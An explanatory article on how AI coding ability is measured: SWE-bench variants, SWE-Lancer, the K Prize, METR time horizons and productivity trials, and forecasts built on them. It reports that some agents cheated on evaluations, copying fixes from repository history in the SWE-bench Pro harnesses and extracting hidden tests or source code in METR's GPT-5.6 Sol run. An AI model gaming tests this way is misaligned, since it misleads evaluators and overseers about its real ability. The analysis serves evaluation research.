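Contest problems leave out much of what programmers do at work. Suppose the accountant from the shop problem complains that the monthly totals "look wrong". The programmer first has to find out which totals, and what the right ones would be. Then the programmer has to find the relevant lines among 200,000 others, which a dozen people wrote over ten years, and discover that the shop's code subtracts refunds on the day of the original sale. The calculation may be a single subtraction, but the repair has to follow the company's conventions without breaking the tax report, which uses the same totals, and somebody else has to be able to understand and change it next year.

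AI coding agents use models to search and edit a project's files and run its programs. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), these models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term effects of their changes. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says these weaknesses force people to step in.

Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks from real software projects. The best-known ones require the model to work in a large codebase, but they remove most of the uncertainty about what to build and hardly test maintenance.

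### How SWE-bench works

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced the first of these benchmarks in *SWE-bench* (2023). The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out the steps that every task follows.

1. A user reports a fault or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. In one task, the issue is that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignores type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable should hold.
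2. A contributor resolved the issue in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. The pull request also contained tests.
3. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
4. The model submits its own change to the code.
5. The grader applies the change and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once somebody has fixed the issue. The other group passed before and should still pass, to show that the change has not broken something else. The model has to pass every test in both groups.

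In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The model has to navigate unfamiliar code, which no programming contest requires. But it can't clarify the issue with the user, and it doesn't have to maintain its change afterwards. The tests also don't show whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The pyreverse task is flawed because its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original contributor chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that fixes the fault correctly but calls its function something else will fail.

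OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, including the pyreverse task. It released them that August as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model, and forecasters, including those behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made predictions about it.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

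| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The function name in the pyreverse task |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | A pull request fixed three faults in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, because OpenAI chose ones that a strong model had trouble solving. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited.

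OpenAI also found that models had memorized answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 identified in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

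These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Later results suggest the number could be large. R&D World (2026) compiled scores from developers' own documents, including 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed. It could do that by reproducing fixes from its training data or by guessing correctly what the tests required, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

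Other evaluators still run the benchmark, with warnings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and uses the 484 tasks that work on its servers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers, a list of the hidden requirements that the tests assume and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. For SWE-bench Verified, a second score that left out the 82 flawed tasks would be easy to publish and quite informative.

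### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Of these, 731 are public. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale publishes scores on them but not the code. It holds back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks.

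The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. The reference solutions in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, and Deng and colleagues say that a professional may need hours or days for a task. To discourage developers from training on the public projects, Scale chose ones with licences that restrict commercial reuse of the code, though a licence cannot technically prevent training.

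SWE-bench Pro is further from daily work than its predecessor in one respect. To prevent failures like the one in the pyreverse task, people added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names that the tests use. One task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalogue. The added requirements name the function to write and the file to put it in, and specify what should happen if Google returns two books for one ISBN. A programmer at work would have to decide most of this or ask someone.

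Without the additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That probably explains much of the drop, but a model that misunderstands a vague request fails in the same way, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The researchers acknowledge that the main scores measure how well models make a change when given detailed instructions, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

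### The best scores in late 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Pro is 90%, 62% or 52%, depending on who ran the test and which tasks they used. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists the results on its page *SWE-bench Pro*.

| Who ran the test | Tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' developers | 731 public | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% |
| Scale | 731 public | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% |
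| Scale | 276 private | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.5% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows exists because Scale has not tested the newest models. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard has no entry for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The harness also affects scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran GPT-5.4 with a plain harness that offered only a command line, and the model solved 50.5% of the public tasks. It solved 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The harness made a much larger difference for the smallest version of the model, which went from 37.4% with the plain harness to 52.1% with Codex, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The smallest version in Codex therefore scored higher than the full model in the plain harness.

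Some harnesses also let models cheat. Their test environments contained each project's full history, including the fix, so an agent with a command line could search for the answer and copy it. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 100 tasks. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find ways around these measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of such copying.

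The private tasks are the best check on memorization and copying from public sources. Scale ran four recent models on both sets with the same harness, and the models scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on the private tasks. Either the models had seen some of the public code or the startups' code is harder to work with. The second explanation would matter more to an employer, whose code is usually private too.

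OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. The best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company had audited the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions asked for a single space where the hidden test required two.

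Some faults can raise scores, such as tests that check too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose this as the main problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. Because the benchmark has both lenient and overly strict tests, no fixed correction would turn a reported score into a true one. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 89.9% must be passing at least 66% of the broken ones.

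Morph reports that Scale released a checked set of 642 public tasks on 22 September 2026. Scores on this set would not be comparable with those in the table.

### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of 1,488 jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid a total of $1 million. In some, the model writes the code, for anything from a small bug fix to a $32,000 feature. In the others, it acts as the manager and picks the best of several technical proposals. Software engineers checked the tests for the coding jobs three times. These tests run the whole application as a user would, so the results depend less on how a function is named than they do in SWE-bench.

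In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management ones, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It would have earned about $403,000, but much of that would have come from the management jobs, and choosing a proposal is much less work than carrying it out. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these results are only of historical interest.

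The prices show what the work was worth to a client, which no other benchmark here does. Because the set contains only jobs that somebody finished, it can't be used to measure how often freelancers succeed. In the management jobs, the correct answer is whatever the original manager chose, so a model that chose a better proposal would be marked wrong.

### What the K Prize measured

The K Prize was an attempt to rule out contamination. Its founder, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve more than 90% of a new version of SWE-bench. Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, said he wanted to measure how AIs do "when they can't cheat". Teams had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025, and the organisers started collecting GitHub issues for the test only after that date, so no entrant could have trained on them. Konwinski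 (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, counted 616 teams.

The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% and received $50,000. In July 2025, Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* presented this as the score of "top AI models". The best scores at the time were 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full SWE-bench, according to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*. The difference between 75% and 7.5% might seem to show that nine-tenths of the models' apparent skill was memory.

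But the top models did not take part. Entries ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models, while the leading SWE-bench scores came from systems without those limits. SWE-bench Verified is also a poor comparison because people had removed many unclear or unfair tasks from it. On the full SWE-bench, which was not filtered this way, the gap is 34% to 7.5%, a factor of about 4.5.

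Differences between models can produce a gap nearly that large even when the tasks are equally new. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 and SWE-Smith-32B, a small open model trained for this kind of task, on the same public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with the same limits on steps and cost. GPT-5 solved 25.9% and SWE-Smith-32B solved 6.8%, a factor of 3.8. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the K Prize used different tasks and limits, but it suggests that the prize's restrictions on entrants explain most of the gap. Konwinski was unsure how much contamination contributed.

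The organisers could have isolated the effect of using new issues by testing the winning system on similar issues from before its training data ended. They could also have run a leading commercial model on the new issues to see how much the restrictions lowered scores. Konwinski said in March 2025 that he was already working on the next phase, but only the first round's results attracted much coverage.

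### Newer benchmarks with vaguer instructions

Several benchmarks from 2026 restore some of the uncertainty that SWE-bench Pro removed. One of them, DeepSWE, replaced SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index. People wrote its tasks from scratch for existing projects, so there is no original fix to remember or copy. The instructions are brief, and the solutions are about 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of the tasks.

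Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has requests that read like messages from a colleague, and bugs that an engineer can find only by running the program and examining its logs. Its basic score counts solutions that work, and its "tasteful" score counts only those that also follow the project's conventions. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) compares four models' scores from July 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, 56.8%, but its tasteful score was only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%, so which of the two is the better programmer depends on how much weight the employer gives to conventions.

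Cognition's FrontierCode uses criteria written by open-source maintainers to judge whether a project would accept a change as it stands. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the second version with 45.5%. This score is an average of weighted marks, with zero for any solution that fails an essential criterion, so it is not the share of tasks solved. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers work on billing, tax and customer accounts in companies' private code, where Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 38.8% of the time. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the margin of error could be as much as 30 percentage points either way.

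### Why these percentages cannot show parity

None of the four main benchmarks includes a measurement of how programmers perform on the same tasks under the same conditions. The closest thing to a human result is the work each task came from.

| Benchmark | Human score | Nearest human result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified | None | The contributors' original fixes |
| SWE-bench Pro | None | The original fixes in public projects and startups |
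| SWE-Lancer | None | The freelancers' finished jobs and the managers' choices |
| K Prize | None | The fixes that projects later adopted |

Every task is in the set because somebody completed it, so these results shouldn't be treated as a human score of 100%. That person usually knew the project, could ask questions and had no deadline. The tests were often part of the same work, so they fit that person's solution. Another programmer, given only the issue and the old code, would fail the pyreverse task for the same reason as a model. OpenAI says the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified are extremely difficult or impossible for people as well, so even an excellent engineer might score below 90%.

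Unlike a Codeforces round, SWE-bench has no human entrants to rank a model against, so its scores don't show how a model compares with a typical programmer. A model that scores 60% is ahead if the median programmer would solve 40% of the same tasks in the same time, and well behind if the programmer would solve 85%. Scores also depend heavily on choices by the benchmark's makers. The same model, GPT-5.5, scored 70% on DeepSWE, 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and 15.9% on the tasteful measure of Senior SWE-Bench.

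AI developers sometimes make their own comparisons with human programmers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, and that the job would have taken a team of engineers weeks. If that estimate is right, the model was far faster than people at this task. But nobody had a team do the same migration, and a company launching a product will naturally pick one of its best examples.

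Measuring a proper human score is affordable, though it costs more than the puzzle test described earlier. If five programmers each spent a working day on each of 100 tasks, the work would take 4,000 hours and cost $240,000 at $60 an hour. The organiser would also have to decide how well the programmers should know the code. People new to a project may spend most of the day finding their way around it, while its maintainers might finish in a morning. A model that beats the newcomers could replace a contractor on a one-off job, but an employer with an established team would want to know how it compares with the maintainers.

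## Code review, long tasks and productivity trials

Benchmarks built from real software mostly score a code change by running tests. An employer also wants to know whether a colleague would approve the change, how big a job the AI can take on alone and how much time it saves. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

### Changes that pass the tests but need more work

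In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the same tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the maintainers' tests.

The agent's changes passed all of those tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the changes, four of which had passed, and judged that the project could not accept any of them as they stood. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault in the table.

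| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the work have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the faults were about equally common in passing and failing changes. Only four changes passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points and small differences aren't meaningful.

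METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. The saving may be smaller in ordinary work, because the reviewers could compare the agent's work with the maintainers' finished version, while a developer usually has to find the faults without one.

The agent may also have been at a disadvantage because both projects have very high standards for documentation and testing, which many companies don't share, and because METR used a simple harness. METR thought better instructions could close some of the gap.

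### Would the maintainers merge it?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which changes came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

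METR therefore treats 68% as full marks. If the maintainers accept a model's change on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the tests alone, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

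A bet that requires maintainers to accept 90% of an AI's changes sets a higher standard than the 68% acceptance rate for work already merged into these projects. The comparison was still unequal, because human contributors can usually revise a change after feedback, while the models had one attempt. METR does not claim that the models lacked the ability to pass review.

Test scores also rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this difference is small and not statistically significant among models that led the field at their release. The faster rise might suggest that models were learning to pass tests rather than to write good code, but most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

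### How METR measures a time horizon

The human changes in that study averaged only about 17 lines. To find out how large a job an AI can complete, METR estimates its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method.

1. People with suitable expertise attempt each task while METR times them. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 30 minutes and two hours and a third gives up, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.
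2. The model attempts the tasks, and METR scores its answers.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It has the same form as the Codeforces rating formula, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the problem's rating:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best.

4. The 50% horizon is the length at which P is 50%, which is h. The 80% horizon is the length at which P is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

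Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The curve P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the success rate and t is the task length, fits these results exactly when h = 8 hours and b = 2/3. For the one-hour tasks, t/h is 1/8 and (1/8)^(2/3) is 1/4, so P = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80%. The model's 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

This model fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour, so a programmer can't count on it to finish an afternoon's work. The eight-hour figure also doesn't show whether the model beats people, because some of the people METR timed failed too.

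### The latest horizons

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
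| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranking of models by time horizon can depend on the reliability level chosen. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% reliability, but shorter at 80%. Anyone betting on "the model with the longest time horizon" therefore has to specify the reliability level.

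In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### What METR warns about

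METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the 228 tasks behind the values in the table. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly for this reason.

The set also has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. Metavert reports that only five take people 16 hours or longer, and that METR placed Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Most of the 228 tasks are of little use for measuring such strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, according to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)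 had already made clear that METR needed much longer tasks, and notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less.

Cheating makes results on long tasks even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or hidden source code that contained the answer. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

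METR ignores failed human attempts, so it may underestimate how long hard tasks take people. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is thus more reliable than any one model's horizon, though it also depends on the tasks. When METR moved to its 228-task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

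A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

A time horizon describes an AI working alone, but in 2025 most programmers used AI as an assistant. METR studied the effect of this assistance in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

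The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers in the trial already knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025, so the result doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general, but it is a reason not to base a bet on productivity on programmers' own estimates of the time they saved. What METR found in its reviews of AI-written changes may explain part of the slowdown, since a developer can spend a long time repairing code that looked nearly finished.

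METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are likely the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

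A later pilot avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone was given the same task, nobody could hold tasks back from the study. But the design compares only the two models, so it can't show how much faster either makes people than working without AI.

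### Large tasks that are cheap to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI is much further ahead than METR's horizons suggest on software tasks that it can check easily and that need no new ideas. He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be only four times as long.

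His explanation is that the AI can correct itself as it goes. Suppose it has to write a replacement for the shop's accounting program. It can give both programs the same inputs, look for differences in their outputs, fix one and repeat the comparison, thousands of times if necessary. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later comparison exposes it.

Easy checking also helps during training, since developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Greenblatt thinks this matters less than the model's ability to check its own work. He sees a much larger gap between tasks the AI can check itself and tasks only its developers can readily check than between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

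He based this partly on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With one or two hours of instructions and some reminders from him, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both. He also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own.

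On an AI research task that required improving something already well optimised, the AI made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt does not identify the two software projects, and he guessed how long they would take humans, so outsiders can't check the factor of 20. He also thinks the 90% horizon is much shorter.

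MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, offers more public evidence. Each task is to rewrite an existing program so that the new version behaves like the original. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes Epoch's April 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 independently rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks.

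The result supports Greenblatt's claim that models can finish very large jobs of this kind. But LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied to the post that MirrorCode was less representative than METR's existing tasks, and that models had partly saturated it while it was still in development. A model can also settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the original, which is rarely possible when a customer wants something new.

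### Verifiability or missing context?

The sharp contrast between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones is also central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), an essay by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who call it a "growing chasm". They and Greenblatt largely agree about where AI is strong, but he concluded that the automation of AI research would probably come sooner than he had thought, while they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

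Other evidence fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's November update had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

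The other common explanation for why models do better on programming puzzles than in programming jobs is missing context. A programmer knows what a particular accountant usually means by "wrong", or why an odd-looking line of code has to stay. Even a capable model may fail if it sees only the request, because it lacks this information.

Neither contest problems nor MirrorCode can show which explanation is right, because they come with both a complete specification and an easy way to check solutions. The table separates the two factors as far as the existing results allow.

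| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Context supplied | Contest problems: AI beats the best people. MirrorCode: AI finishes a job that would take a person weeks. | METR's August 2025 study: 0 of 15 changes mergeable. Philosophical arguments: AI does worse than people. |
| Context missing | SWE-bench Pro without the added requirements: GPT-5 falls from 25.9% to 8.4%. | Everyday work at Epoch AI: the best models score 65%. |

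METR's August 2025 study is the most useful comparison. METR read all 18 tasks and judged that none required private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public. Yet none of the agent's changes was mergeable. Most of the faults were in documentation, tests and style, even though the agent could have looked up each project's conventions. Missing information therefore can't explain the result, but the agent's failure to use the available information might.

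A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had similar trouble. METR (2026) found in June that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks, and that it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended project.

GPT-5's drop on SWE-bench Pro suggests that context still matters, even if overly strict tests caused some of the drop. The Epoch result is harder to interpret because the tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), such as graphic design and planning research, require a model to gather context and are also hard to check automatically. Either difficulty could explain the result.

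Verifiability doesn't explain everything either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A computer can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so having some automatic check is not enough for agents to succeed. Such tests may be expensive, though, in which case Greenblatt would not count the tasks as cheap to check.

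On this evidence, verifiability explains more of the gap than missing context does, at least in open-source projects, where most of the context is public. Context may well matter more inside companies. An employer could test this by giving a model the same real tasks twice, once as written and once with a briefing from a colleague who knows the background, and having other colleagues grade the results without knowing which ones came from the briefing.

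### How far the gap had narrowed by late 2026

AI improved most in the length of the tasks it could finish. METR's revised estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was one hour, meaning that it could finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. By November 2026, the best models had reached about a working week, roughly 40 times as long, although METR had changed its test tasks in the meantime.

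Progress on work that requires judgment was slower. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still did not find the designs useful.

The gap was still wide on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents performed on its employees' research tasks. Udinmwen reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had put the difference between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal ones at a factor of only two or three, but his estimate was rough and the tasks were not the same.

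The difference looks even larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These may understate the models' abilities because real requests can be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect programmer could not reach 80%.

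In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest, on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Much of that work is not programming, so the result is only indirect evidence about programmers' jobs. The most direct evidence is METR's study with maintainers, but it included no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it can't show how many of the latest models' changes would pass review.

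## How forecasts of AI coding ability turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted when AI would succeed at programming puzzles and everyday software work. A forecast was too early if AI reached the milestone after the predicted date, and too late if AI reached it before then. Some forecasts can't be judged, usually because nobody measured what they predicted.

### Three ways to forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used all the main methods to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast was part of their research for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

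One method is to extend a trend. In early 2025, the best 80% time horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, or roughly 250 hours. That is 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so reaching it would take ten doublings, or 45 months, until December 2028. Lifland thought the horizon would need to be ten years of work, which would take just over 16 doublings, until April 2031.

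Both also thought there was a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case all the doublings together can never take more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however long a horizon the job requires, and the two dates move to August 2027 and April 2028. These calculations leave out several adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development. Anyone who extends a trend therefore has to assume both the shape of the curve and the level that counts as success, with little evidence about either.

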